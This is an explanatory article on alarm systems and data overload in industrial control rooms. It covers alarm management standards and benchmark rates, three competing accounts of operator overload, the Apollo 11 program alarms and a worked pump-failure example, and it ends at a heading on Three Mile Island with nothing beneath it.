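# Data overload in automated control rooms: do fewer alarms and more automation solve it?

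## What do control room operators do, and how do alarm systems work?

A control room is where a small crew runs an industrial system too large or too dangerous to run by hand, such as a power station, a refinery, a chemical plant or a pipeline hundreds of kilometres long. Instruments throughout the system send temperatures, pressures, flows and levels to screens in the room, and a computer raises an alarm when certain readings leave their permitted range. Data overload occurs when operators receive more of this information than they can interpret. It tends to be worst when something has gone wrong, which is when they most need the information. Engineers have usually responded by reducing the number of alarms and automating more of the work.

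### Supervisory control

For most of a shift, automatic controllers run the process while the operator supervises. A controller repeatedly compares a measurement, such as the level in a tank, with a target value and opens or closes a valve to reduce the difference. The operator chooses the targets, watches the results, and takes over when a controller fails or meets a situation it cannot handle. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Many plants also have a separate safety system that automatically shuts equipment down if a reading becomes dangerous. Most alarms should alert the operator once the controllers can no longer keep the process under control, ideally well before the safety system stops it.

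The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 report *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* divides the operator's job into five tasks: monitoring the plant, detecting disturbances, assessing the situation, planning a response and carrying it out. Alarm systems exist mainly to help with monitoring and detection, because no one can watch thousands of readings. Working out what a disturbance means is still largely the crew's job.

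Automation takes away manual work but gives operators more to monitor. Traub and Hudson, in *Alarm Management Strategies on Ships Bridges and Railway Control Rooms*, point out that a single new automated system can add three things to watch: the function it performs, its health, and its current mode. They also warn that operators who only monitor, and step in only when the automation breaks down, may lack the practice to do so well. A Paris metro train derailed in 2000 after its automatic pilot failed and a driver unused to manual control took over.

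### One alarm, from sensor to response

IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), a guide from the oil and gas producers' association, lists the main functions of an alarm system as detection, generation, processing, presentation and response. To see what happens at each stage, suppose a tank overflows at 95 per cent full, engineers have set a high-level alarm at 80 per cent, and the level is rising by one percentage point a minute.

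A sensor in the tank sends the level to the control system, which compares it with the alarm limit, or setpoint. When the reading passes the limit of 80, the alarm becomes active. Because liquid in a tank sloshes, the reading could waver between 79.8 and 80.2 and switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. Engineers therefore add a deadband, so that the alarm clears only when the level has dropped to a lower value, perhaps 78. They may also add a delay, so that the alarm becomes active only after the reading has stayed above 80 for several seconds.

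Processing logic in the software may then hide the alarm if the tank is out of service, or change its priority. If the alarm is not hidden, a horn sounds and a light or a line of text flashes. The operator presses a button to acknowledge the alarm, which silences the horn and turns the flashing light steady. Acknowledgement records only that someone has noticed the alarm, and does not stop the tank from filling.

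The operator now has to find out why the alarm went off. An inlet valve may have stuck open, a pump downstream may have stopped, or the sensor may be wrong, and each calls for a different action. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) models the whole sequence as detect, diagnose and respond. Once the operator has acted and the level has fallen through the deadband, the alarm returns to normal.

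All of this has to happen between the alarm limit and the point of harm, which are 15 minutes apart in the example. If closing the inlet takes two minutes to have any effect, the operator has 13 minutes to notice, diagnose and act. The IEC standard's term for this margin is the allowable response time. Lowering the limit to 70 per cent would add ten minutes, but it would also produce more alarms from ordinary fluctuations that need no action. Those extra alarms can make other faults harder to notice.

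### Panels of lights and scrolling lists

Older control rooms show alarms on an annunciator panel, a wall or desk of small labelled tiles, each with a lamp behind it. A tile flashes when its alarm becomes active, glows steadily once an operator acknowledges it, and goes dark when the condition has passed. Each alarm has a fixed place, so experienced operators can recognise a familiar fault from the pattern of lit tiles before reading the labels.

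On a computer list, each new alarm adds a line of text with its time, priority and description, usually at the top, and pushes the older lines down. A list can hold any number of alarms and, unlike a plain panel, shows the order in which they arrived. But alarms have no fixed position on it, so two from the same pump may sit thirty lines apart with unrelated messages between them. The screen also shows a limited number of lines. During a flood, a critical alarm can scroll off the summary screen before the operator has seen it, according to *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* (2015).

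Nuclear operators who tried several alarm displays for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission strongly supported giving each alarm a fixed position. They found important alarms easier to locate on tiles, and preferred tiles to the other displays when many alarms were active. But an advanced plant may have many thousands of possible alarms, and a tile for each is hardly practical. *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from EEMUA, a British-based association of industrial equipment users, covers embedding alarm symbols in process diagrams as an alternative to panels and lists.

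The change of technology also made alarms easier to add. An alarm tile needs a lamp, wiring and wall space. *Examination of Events That Occur during an Alarm Flood* observes that configuring an alarm in a modern system costs much less than deciding whether the plant needs it.

### The vocabulary of alarm management

A nuisance alarm is one that needs no response. The most common kind is a chattering alarm, which switches repeatedly between active and normal because a reading hovers near its limit. According to VanCamp (2016), in *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, an alarm is usually counted as chattering if it activates three or more times within a minute. VanCamp, who worked for the control-system maker Emerson and sat on the committee behind the American alarm standard, also describes redundant alarms. When a pump stops unexpectedly, for example, the system may correctly report the pump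 failure, low flow at the outlet and low discharge pressure, giving the operator three alarms for one problem.

A standing alarm is one whose condition persists. Engineers call it stale after a long period, often 24 hours. Stale alarms fill the alarm list without giving operators new information. They commonly come from idle equipment, or from faults that the operator has done everything possible to address and that now need a repair crew.

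Operators use priority to decide which alarm to deal with first. Engineers normally assign it based on how bad the consequence would be if nobody acted and how much time there is to act. It is useful only if few alarms get the top priority. VanCamp describes sites that grade alarms by the worst imaginable chain of events, in which the operator's action fails and then the protective system does too. A large share of their alarms ends up in the top class, so priority no longer helps operators choose among them.

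In alarm rationalisation, a team of specialists reviews each alarm against a written alarm philosophy, decides whether it should exist, at what limit and with what priority, and records the reasons. Because a full review takes a lot of work, IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) accepts that an existing plant may begin with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat most. This can greatly reduce the number of alarms, since VanCamp writes that in many control systems as few as ten sources out of thousands generate about 80 per cent of the alarms an operator receives.

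Suppression keeps an active alarm from reaching the operator. An operator may shelve a troublesome alarm for a limited time, designers may write logic that hides an alarm under specified conditions, or staff may take an alarm out of service for maintenance. Suppression does not change the underlying condition, so the alarm list may be short because the plant is healthy or because many alarms are suppressed.

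A state-based alarm changes its limit or visibility depending on the plant's operating state. Low flow through a pump matters when the unit is running but is expected after a planned shutdown. Engineers often set limits only for full operation, so a unit that changes state can set off dozens of alarms about conditions that are normal for its new state. Traub and Hudson describe the converse case on ships, where an alarm that is minor in one operating state may be critical in another.

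An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The usual threshold is more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes per operator. Under EEMUA's rule, the flood ends when fewer than 5 alarms arrive in a 10-minute interval.

### The benchmark rates and the evidence for them

Plants judge their alarm systems against numbers from three documents. EEMUA published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and a fourth edition in November 2024. The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the American standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. The current edition is *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), though ISA has since reported that its committee is beginning work on a third revision. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, treats ISA-18.2 as recognised good practice. IEC adapted ISA-18.2 into the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014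 and published a second edition in December 2022, with what it describes as minor technical changes.

The IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, collected the main alarm targets in 2021, using the third edition of EEMUA's guide. All rates are per operator, and the Centre advises smaller plants and other industries to adjust them.

| Measure | Target | Poor, in the Centre's grading | Origin of the target |
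|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | about 1 | more than 2 | ISA, IEC, EEMUA |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 | ISA, IEC |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 2.5% | ISA, IEC |
| Stale alarms | under 5 (EEMUA: under 10) | more than 20 | ISA, IEC, EEMUA |
| Split of priorities | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | no figure | ISA, IEC, EEMUA |

The first two rows need separate attention because an average can look acceptable even when operators cannot keep up during the worst hours. In VanCamp's month of data from one system, alarms averaged 16.5 an hour overall, 7.9 outside floods and 100.7 during them. Those figures imply that floods took up roughly 9 per cent of the time but accounted for more than half of all alarms. Nicolson (2014) explains in *EEMUA 191* that EEMUA's third edition therefore grades a system separately for steady running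 and for upsets.

VanCamp says that the alarm-rate targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that validating them needs more research on human performance. The IChemE Safety Centre explains the steady-running target by the time an operator needs to evaluate an alarm, act, and see the process begin to recover, which is about ten minutes. The upset target allows one minute for each alarm.

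Later evidence supported that one-minute figure. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a study from the previous year in which researchers coded videos of operators handling upsets in a training simulator. The operators took about 49 seconds on average to respond to an alarm. Earlier work on mental workload had suggested that people should not be busy for more than 80 per cent of the time available. Ten alarms in ten minutes would take 490 of the 600 seconds, or 82 per cent, just over that limit. Twenty would take 980 seconds, more than the operator has.

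The calculation supports ten alarms only as a reasonable upper bound. It uses an average and treats alarms as separate jobs in a queue, but during a real fault the meaning of one alarm may depend on the five before it. EEMUA acknowledged part of this problem in its original grading, warning that even fewer than ten alarms could be difficult if several required a complex response. Member companies of the consortium that ran the study also complained that the targets took no account of a unit's size, complexity or level of automation.

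Plants find the alarm target for steady operation much easier to meet than the one for upsets. Reising and Montgomery gathered data from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America. About a third averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes, and the mean was 2.3, compared with roughly 5 in an earlier survey by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Only two consoles came close to the upset target, and 24 recorded at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Alarm rates across the industry were probably higher, since the companies tended to supply data from their better consoles. Experimenters have directly tested whether operators do better when alarm rates fall.

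### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Such experiments need to measure workload, the demand that a task places on the operator. The 80 per cent rule expresses workload as time needed divided by time available, which suits visible actions but misses the effort of thinking. Most researchers therefore also ask the operator, commonly with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. A high score on the performance scale means the work went badly.

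In the full version, the person then compares the six scales in 15 pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked, and the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings. Either way, the result is the person's own judgement after the event. It can show that one display felt harder to use than another, but not why.

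Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This follows the three-level definition by Mica Endsley, who also devised the best-known test of situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks operators questions such as whether the pressure in a vessel is rising, which system has failed or what the level will be in five minutes. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's record. Critics object that the method interrupts the work and rewards memory, while a good operator may simply know where to look. An alternative leaves the displays on and times the answers. Other methods ask operators to rate their own awareness, but people who have missed something do not know they have missed it.

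## Is data overload a problem of too much data, too little time or unclear meaning?

Questionnaires and freeze tests can show that operators are overloaded, but the right remedy depends on the cause. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) distinguishes three explanations. In the clutter account, the problem is too much data on display. In the workload account, it is too little time to deal with the data. In the significance account, it is the difficulty of telling which data matter in the present situation.

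David Woods and Emily Patterson worked at Ohio State University, and Emilie Roth at the firm Roth Cognitive Engineering. They wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted to help its intelligence analysts, but they drew on earlier studies of nuclear control rooms, space shuttle mission control, airliner cockpits and operating theatres. They favour the significance account, so the other two accounts deserve more attention than Woods, Patterson and Roth give them.

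### More data without more understanding

All three accounts are attempts to explain what Woods and colleagues call the data availability paradox. Each generation of computers makes data easier to collect, send and display, while people's ability to interpret it grows slowly, if at all. Operators want access to every reading they might need, yet each extra reading makes the useful ones harder to find. Woods and colleagues cite a 1983 finding by Joyce and Lapinski that all the necessary data had been physically available but nobody could combine them into a full picture. They add that most accident reports contain some version of that statement.

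People can nevertheless find one important item in a large amount of data. In August 1977 Jerry Ehman was checking a printout from Ohio State's radio telescope, which was searching for signals from other civilisations. The printout had fifty columns, one for each radio channel, and each column showed the signal's strength as one character every 12 seconds. Most signals were weak. In one column Ehman noticed the sequence 6, E, Q, U, J, 5 and wrote "Wow!" beside it. The letters continued the scale above 9, so U meant about 30 times the background level. The rise and fall matched what the telescope would record as the Earth's rotation carried it past a fixed point in the sky.

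Ehman knew what background noise looked like and what a signal from space ought to look like, whereas a newcomer would have seen only rows of characters. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that experts also miss important things in such displays, so the example shows that people can spot what matters in them, but not how reliably they do so.

### The clutter account

The clutter account assumes that people can take in only a limited amount at once, and that everything on a screen competes for attention, including items the operator does not need. Its remedy is to delete data, move them to secondary screens or highlight a small important subset. Designers of computer displays adopted this idea in the early 1980s. Some guidelines limited how much of a screen should be lit, and one gave an optimum of 18 per cent of the pixels.

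The best argument for showing less data comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In a 1971 essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so most of the burden falls on the reader and not the sender. Alarms fit this description well, since they are easy to add to a modern control system but take the operator's attention every time they sound.

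The case that overload comes from too much data is strongest for nuisance alarms. If a chattering alarm sounds forty times, the last thirty-nine activations add almost no information. Because a few sources often produce most activations, as VanCamp observed, a plant could remove much of the load without changing most of its alarms.

Woods and colleagues first object that counting items is a poor way to measure confusion. They quote the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who remarked in 1923 that someone looking out of a window could in theory count 327 shades of brightness and colour, but sees a house, trees and sky. People group what they see into objects before they judge whether there is too much of it. Adding marks can even make a display clearer. For example, a shaded band showing the normal range on a gauge lets the operator see at a glance whether the reading is high.

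Hiding data can also move the problem elsewhere. An item taken off one screen usually goes to another, and the operator must then know that it exists, suspect that it matters and find the right screen.

Their main objection is that a usually minor piece of data can be decisive. They mention a nuclear accident scenario that is hard to diagnose because the critical reading is normally unimportant. Their other example is the 1997 civil war in Zaire, in which Laurent Kabila unexpectedly emerged as the rebel leader. Earlier reports of his ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda had looked minor, but they helped explain the war once he was in charge. A filter set up a year earlier could reasonably have discarded those reports.

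This is a strong objection to ranking data once and for all, but it shows only that filtering can remove important data. An operator can also miss the decisive alarm among two hundred others, and only comparing operators' performance with and without filtering can establish which problem is worse. Woods and colleagues report that designers had tried data reduction and fixed priorities in alarm systems with "minimal success", but they cite an earlier article by Woods for this and give no figures.

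### The workload account

According to the workload account, operators may understand every item and still have too many to handle in the time available. Its remedy is to give some of the work to machines, which can search, sort, summarise or carry out routine actions.

Some cases of data overload are hard to explain except as too much data for the time available. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) describes an intelligence analyst who had 24 hours to report on the military command structure of a country that no analyst had been following. A keyword search found 42,000 documents, and the analyst could scan about 15,000 a day. Scanning them all would have taken nearly three days, however clearly they were arranged. Alarms can also arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. At the response times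 that Reising and Montgomery reported, one operator cannot handle twenty alarms in ten minutes.

Simon's essay supports this remedy too, provided the machine takes in more information than it gives out, or in Simon's phrase "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Otherwise, the machine doesn't reduce the demand on people's attention. A program that condenses a hundred alarms into one summary meets this condition if the operator no longer has to read the alarms themselves. If they still have to, the summary adds to their reading.

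Woods and colleagues take the idea that overload comes from too little time more seriously than the idea that it comes from too much data. They call it a potentially useful way to think about overload in general and a useful one for intelligence analysis, where electronic sources were multiplying while agencies cut staff. They suggest that software could help by sorting reports by quality or by warning analysts that they had searched too narrowly.

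They consider automation necessary but not sufficient. Someone still has to know what the machine is doing, judge whether it is right and decide when to step in. If operators have to do this at the busiest moments, the result is clumsy automation, which saves effort mainly when they have time to spare.

They also argue that a machine that selects data for the operator must take context into account, just as a person must. Its designers have to build in a model of which data matter in which circumstances. Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002), in a short paper with the same title as the 1998 report, write that for any non-trivial setting such models "can never be more than approximate". The machine may therefore fail in situations its designers did not consider. Some early diagnostic programs could not even keep up with the incoming data, because they tried to explain every change in it.

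By this argument, no machine can always be right, but one could still be right more often than a busy operator, whose own understanding of the plant is also approximate. It matters more whether the machine and the operator tend to make the same mistakes, and whether the operator can tell when the machine is wrong.

### The significance account

The significance account rests on context sensitivity: the meaning of a piece of data depends on other data, earlier events, and what the observer expects and wants to do (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 2002). This creates a circular problem for operators, who need some idea of what is happening to know which readings are relevant, but need readings to form that idea.

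Their main example is the message "valve X is closed". On its own, it gives the position of one component. An operator who knows that the valve should be open in the current operating mode can tell from the message that it is in the wrong position, and the obvious response is to open it.

Suppose valve X is on path A, one of the routes for supplying reservoir H. Path A is unavailable while the valve is closed. If the plant is not using the path, it has lost an option but nothing else has gone wrong. If the plant is supposed to be filling the reservoir through path A, the message indicates a disturbance already under way. The operator would check whether the flow is below its target or the reservoir is running low.

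Even then, the closed valve may not matter much, because another path may be supplying the reservoir or the plant in its current state may not need it. The operator may reasonably deal with something more urgent first. The same message, "valve X is closed", can therefore mean an emergency or a minor detail, depending on the situation.

An alarm's meaning also depends on what the operator is doing when it arrives. During normal running, it may be the first sign of trouble. During diagnosis, it may support one explanation, contradict another or suggest a new one. Once the operator has begun to act on an explanation, the same alarm may mean that the plant is not responding as expected and that the explanation is therefore wrong.

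A fixed priority cannot capture all this. State-based alarms capture some of it because they account for the plant's operating mode. Woods and colleagues endorse using contextual data this way where engineers understand the effect of context well. But an alarm system usually has no data on which explanation the operator has in mind.

Woods and colleagues prefer to keep the data and organise them around the relationships that give them meaning. For valve X, a display might draw all the supply paths to reservoir H together, with the actual flow in each beside its target. The operator could then see at once whether the closed valve mattered. Woods and colleagues summarise the principle as "organization precedes selectivity", meaning that people can pick out what matters only after the data are grouped into meaningful objects and events. Their aim is better observability, so that a display helps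 people notice important things they were not looking for.

This account explains why accidents look so avoidable afterwards. Investigators know what happened, so they can list the few readings that would have revealed the fault. The operators had those readings too, but nothing marked them as important.

### The Apollo 11 program alarms

Woods and colleagues take another example from the first Moon landing. On 20 July 1969, as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended, a warning light came on and their computer displayed the code 1202. They had never seen that alarm in training. Woods and colleagues quote flight controllers asking one another what a 1202 was.

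The computer had more work to do than time to do it, according to *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004). Eyles, one of the programmers, attributes this to a radar connection that was taking up about 13 per cent of the computer's time. Each job needed one of seven small blocks of memory, and code 1202 meant that none was free, according to *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (Adler, 1998). Adler, who worked on the same software, writes that the computer then restarted itself and resumed the essential jobs, such as steering the engine and running the astronauts' display, without the unnecessary radar work.

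Controllers who knew what the code stood for still needed other information to decide whether to continue the landing or abort. A recent review had concluded that it was safe to continue after a 1202 alarm unless the alarm occurred too often or the spacecraft left its planned path. Steve Bales, the guidance officer in Houston, took advice from colleagues and decided to continue. His decision reached the crew about half a minute after the alarm. Four more alarms followed, three of them 1202s and one a related code, 1201, and Houston gave the same answer each time.

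There were only five alarms during the descent, and halving that number would not have told anyone what they meant. This supports the significance account. But the alarms also used up attention, as Simon would have expected. Armstrong later said that the crew concentrated on clearing them and keeping the spacecraft flying, and so could not study the landing site properly. The computer kept working through its own overload by handling jobs in a fixed order of importance. This worked because the programmers could identify in advance which jobs were essential to a landing.

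The controllers had prepared as well. Smithsonian Magazine's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* recounts a simulation eleven days before launch in which trainers triggered a 1201 alarm. Bales could not work out what it meant and aborted the simulated landing. The trainers criticised the decision and had the team practise program alarms for four more hours the next day. According to NASA, Jack Garman, an engineer supporting Bales, had also listed all the computer's alarms before the flight and recognised 1202 immediately.

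So a small team had worked out beforehand much of the context relevant to a known alarm at a known stage of a flight, and had turned it into a rule. Software could apply such a rule too, by counting the alarms and checking the trajectory. The episode therefore counts against any version of the significance account on which nobody can specify in advance how context changes an alarm's meaning. The account is more plausible for faults that nobody has rehearsed.

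### Evidence for the significance account

Psychological research supports part of the account. Woods and colleagues cite eye-movement studies that found people scanning a picture or display tend to look at the areas most informative for them. Readers similarly attend to the places in a story where they expect something important to happen. These findings make it plausible that expectations and goals guide attention in a control room, but they do not show that failures of this process are the main cause of overload there.

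Woods and colleagues base that larger claim mostly on accidents and on observations of people using new systems at work. Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001) defend this method in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*. They treat every new system as a hypothesis about what would help people, and its introduction into a workplace as a natural experiment. They argue that laboratory studies often remove the tools people normally think with, as when a memory experiment forbids pencil and paper.

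That is a fair reason to study real work, but it does not replace a controlled comparison. A new computer system may come with new procedures, training or staffing, any of which could explain a change in performance. Their own project ended with animated mock-ups of displays for analysts.

The study of intelligence analysts by Patterson, Roth and Woods offers more direct evidence. They asked ten professionals with 7 to 30 years' experience to explain why Europe's Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight in 1996 and what the consequences were. The analysts had about 2,000 documents, a keyword search tool and three to four hours. The eight whose results were usable each narrowed the collection to a few hundred documents at most, opened between 4 and 29, and relied mainly on one to four.

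The researchers had identified nine documents as particularly good. Four analysts relied on some of these, and none of the four made an inaccurate statement in the briefing afterwards. They read 22 documents on average and spent 78 minutes on the task. The other four read 7 documents in 32 minutes and made an average of 1.5 inaccurate statements.

The analysts who spent more time and read more did better, and Patterson and colleagues thought persistence best explained who found the good documents. This seems to be only weak support for the workload account, because the quicker analysts do not appear to have run out of time. Their sessions were several times longer than they needed. One stopped because the remaining documents seemed, from their titles, unlikely to add anything new. This analyst had already read two incompatible explanations of why the rocket swerved, and gave no sign of noticing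 the conflict. Another noticed the same conflict and chose the later and more authoritative source.

More reading probably helped, but the quicker analysts did not know they needed to read more. Titles and dates gave them little idea of what they were missing, which is the central difficulty in the significance account. The study is too small to be conclusive, and the researchers grouped the analysts only after seeing which documents they had used. Everyone also had the same search tool, so the results cannot show whether a better-organised display would have helped.

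### Could the significance account be wrong?

The view that data overload is a problem of unclear meaning can explain almost any result, which limits its value. If removing alarms helps operators, defenders of this view can say that those alarms had no significance in the situation. If a reorganised display fails, they can say that its designers chose the wrong relationships to show.

Woods and colleagues anticipate the second problem when they list "catches" in their own remedies. A designer may organise the data around a model that does not suit the task. A new display may work only in the setting it was built for. When data are uncertain and mistakes have serious consequences, experts tend to go back to the raw readings. Woods and colleagues are honest about these limits, but each one could also be used to excuse a display that does not work.

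The account becomes testable if researchers state in advance what a display should achieve. Woods and colleagues offer three criteria in their short paper. A successful design should lead people to consider more explanations, draw their attention to important data they were not looking for, and help them keep track of conflicting evidence. They single out one especially hard test: whether people notice new information that overturns what they had believed. There would be strong evidence against the account if a display built on these principles did no better than a conventional one when operators faced an unfamiliar fault, while a simple filter on the same data improved their diagnoses.

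### What each account predicts

The three accounts lead to different expectations about the main ways of improving a control room.

| Change | Clutter account | Workload account | Significance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the alarms | Operators find important alarms faster and make fewer mistakes | Performance improves if the removed alarms were taking up time | The effect depends on which alarms go, and losing a vital clue makes diagnosis worse |
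| Automate tasks | Little changes unless data also leave the screen | Performance improves if the machine takes over work in busy periods | Performance improves in situations the designers foresaw, with little benefit or even harm in others |
| Reorganise the same data | Little changes, because the amount is the same | Performance improves only if operators save time | Diagnosis improves, especially for unfamiliar faults |

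An experiment that removes only nuisance alarms cannot distinguish between the three accounts, because all of them allow for some improvement. The workload account, however, implies a limit on the gain. Cutting the number of alarms in a ten-minute period from twenty to ten saves about eight minutes of work if operators were responding to all of them, but very little if they were already ignoring the ten that were removed.

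A more revealing experiment would hide alarms according to a fixed priority and then simulate a fault for which one of the hidden alarms is the best clue. The clutter account still predicts better performance, because the operator has fewer alarms to search. The significance account predicts worse performance on that fault, even if performance improves on familiar ones. Researchers would need to include both kinds of fault, since an average over mostly familiar faults could hide the decline.

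Automation needs a similar comparison. If lack of time is the main problem, automating operators' routine tasks should give them enough time to diagnose the fault correctly. If they have that time and still misunderstand what is happening, lack of time is not the main problem. Lower scores on a workload questionnaire would not distinguish these outcomes, because work can become easier without operators understanding the plant any better.

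Reorganising the display while keeping the same data is the clearest way to test the clutter account against the significance account. It separates the significance and workload accounts less well, because a good layout also saves time. Experimenters could therefore give some operators the old display and more time. If those operators diagnose unfamiliar faults as well as the people with the new display, the new layout's advantage was probably speed. If they still misread the situation, the old display obscured the meaning of the data in a way that extra time could not fix.

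## Why do alarm systems fail while a fault is spreading?

Control room operators have to keep a running plant safe while they diagnose a fault whose effects are still spreading. David Woods calls this dynamic fault management, and pilots, spacecraft controllers and anaesthetists do it too. A mechanic with a broken pump on a workbench can instead test one part at a time without the fault getting worse. Most of an operator's alarms arrive while a fault is spreading, when there is least time to work out what they mean.

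### Diagnosis while the process keeps running

Operators may have to respond to a fault before they know its cause, and their response can make the cause harder to find. Opening a valve to relieve pressure alters flows and levels elsewhere, so a later alarm may come from the original fault, from a controller reacting to it, or from the operator's own action. An anaesthetist faces the same difficulty when a patient's blood pressure suddenly drops. They may have to raise it before knowing why it dropped, and the drug that raises it can also change the heart rate, which might have pointed to the cause.

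Keeping a process stable and diagnosing its faults may also call for different kinds of thinking. *Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* cites Landeweerd's 1979 proposal that control directs attention to what will happen next, while diagnosis means working back from symptoms to a cause. Wickens suggested in 1984 that the two tasks may compete for attention. If they do, an operator who is busy stabilising the plant will diagnose less well, even if either task would be easy alone. Landeweerd's contrast is probably too sharp, as the paper also points out, because people also look ahead when diagnosing a fault. For example, an operator might close a valve to see whether the pressure responds.

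Experience helps, but less than one might expect. Stanton (1994) cites the psychologist James Reason, who studied human error, for the view that incidents may start in a familiar way but rarely develop predictably. Reason went further and called each incident "a truly novel event in which past experience counts for little", which is too strong. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island closely resembled one at another American nuclear plant 18 months earlier, and knowing about that accident would have helped the operators a great deal, but nobody had told them.

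### An interruption of unknown importance

Woods regards an alarm as one way to direct a person's attention. A nurse who notices an odd trace on a monitor during an operation can direct the surgeon's attention to it by pointing or speaking up sharply, or can wait until the surgeon has finished a stitch. The nurse can see what the surgeon is doing, and the surgeon can hear how worried the nurse is. An alarm system has only a horn and a flashing line of text, and usually no data on what the operator is doing.

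The operator has to decide whether an alarm is worth interrupting the current task, but finding out means reading the alarm and often calling up another screen, which already interrupts the task. This matters little when there is one alarm an hour. When alarms arrive every few seconds, an operator who investigates each one never gets back to the diagnosis, but ignoring them all may mean missing the one that shows the diagnosis is wrong.

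A well-designed alarm should therefore let people judge its importance without stopping what they are doing, perhaps from its sound or, as on the old tile panels, from its position.

Woods calls the shortcomings of alarm systems the "alarm problem". Stanton et al. report in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that typical complaints include nuisance alarms, standing alarms, messages that only report status, such as "pump running", and an avalanche of alarms whenever the plant has a major upset or changes its operating mode. Frequent false alarms can do harm well before an emergency by teaching operators to doubt the real ones.

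Stanton et al. also cite Hickling's 1992 estimate that a major incident at a nuclear power station may produce between 50 and 300 alarms a minute. At Reising and Montgomery's reported figure of 49 seconds per alarm, dealing with the alarms from a single minute would take between 41 minutes and four hours. Operators can't work through that many alarms one at a time, so they have to look for patterns or ignore most of them.

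### A pump failure, minute by minute

An invented example shows where so many alarms come from. Raw materials flow from a feed tank into a chemical reactor, where they combine and give off heat. The product then goes to a column that purifies it. One pump circulates cooling water around the reactor, and a second pump is on standby. Both pumps draw their water through the same strainer, a coarse filter. Debris has now blocked the strainer, which has no sensor.

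| Minute | What happens | New alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first pump runs short of water, shakes and trips | Pump vibration high; pump stopped; water pressure low; water flow low |
| 1 | The standby pump starts automatically, restores some flow for a few seconds, then trips too | Standby pump started; its vibration high; standby pump stopped; water pressure low again; water flow low again |
| 3 | The reactor heats up, and its controller opens the cooling valve fully, to no effect | Temperature high on three sensors; cooling valve fully open |
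| 5 | Pressure rises, and another controller vents gas into a collecting drum | Reactor pressure high on two sensors; vent valve open; drum pressure high |
| 6 | The safety system shuts off the feed | Safety trip; feed valve closed; feed flow low; feed pump pressure high |
| 8 | The feed tank fills, because another unit still supplies it, and the column runs short | Feed tank level high; column inlet flow, level, temperature and pressure low; column pump stopped; product flow low |

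That makes 28 alarms in about eight minutes, which would take 23 minutes to work through at 49 seconds each. The operator's most useful step would be to notice in the second minute that two pumps have failed in the same way and so probably share a cause. The operator could then shut off the feed by hand, which would stop the reactor producing heat before the safety system had to act. But five alarms arrive in that minute, and the low-flow alarm briefly clears while the standby pump is running. An operator who glances at the list then could conclude that the standby pump has solved the problem.

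Several ordinary design choices produce this flood. Engineers usually set alarm limits for normal running, but low readings in the column are expected once the safety system has shut off the feed. Ten of the last eleven alarms result from the plant shutting down as designed. The exception is the high-level alarm for the feed tank, which will overflow unless somebody stops the other unit from filling it. State-based alarm rules could hide most of the ten, but a crude rule that hid every alarm after a safety trip would also hide the one for the feed tank.

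Giving each measurement its own alarm also produces redundant alarms, such as the three for the same rise in temperature. Each one probably looked sensible to the engineer who configured it, since on another day it could be the first sign of trouble. The engineer had no reason to expect them all to go off together.

Fixed priorities then put the flood of alarms in the wrong order. In normal operation, a cold column spoils the product within minutes, so its alarm may have high priority. The feed tank's alarm may have low priority, because the feed pump normally draws the level down and the operator has hours to respond. With the feed shut off, nothing leaves the tank. An operator who follows the priorities will therefore attend to the column, where there is nothing to do, before the tank.

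All this gets worse as the fault spreads, because more readings pass their alarm limits while the time left to prevent damage shrinks. When automatic systems start a pump or open a vent, they change still more readings and often generate a status message too. The alarm system therefore gives operators very little work during quiet hours and a great deal during an upset.

### Why the first alarm may not be the cause

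An operator might hope to find the cause by going back to the earliest alarm on the list. But an alarm's place in the order depends on how its limit was chosen as well as on what happened in the plant. For a reading that moves at a steady rate:

time until the alarm = (distance from the normal value to the limit ÷ rate of change) + any delay

Suppose the first pump weakens instead of stopping. Cooling flow drops to 75 per cent of normal, but the low-flow limit is 70 per cent, so no alarm sounds. The reactor warms by half a degree a minute. If the high-temperature alarm is set four degrees above normal and has no delay, it sounds after eight minutes. The pump stops after twelve minutes and sets off the low-flow alarm. The alarm list therefore shows the high temperature four minutes before the low flow that caused it.

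In the original version of the example, the cause never appears on the list because the strainer has no sensor. An operator can still infer it from the two identical pump failures, but only by comparing the alarms and knowing that the pumps share a supply. According to the significance account, a display should make this sort of relationship visible.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

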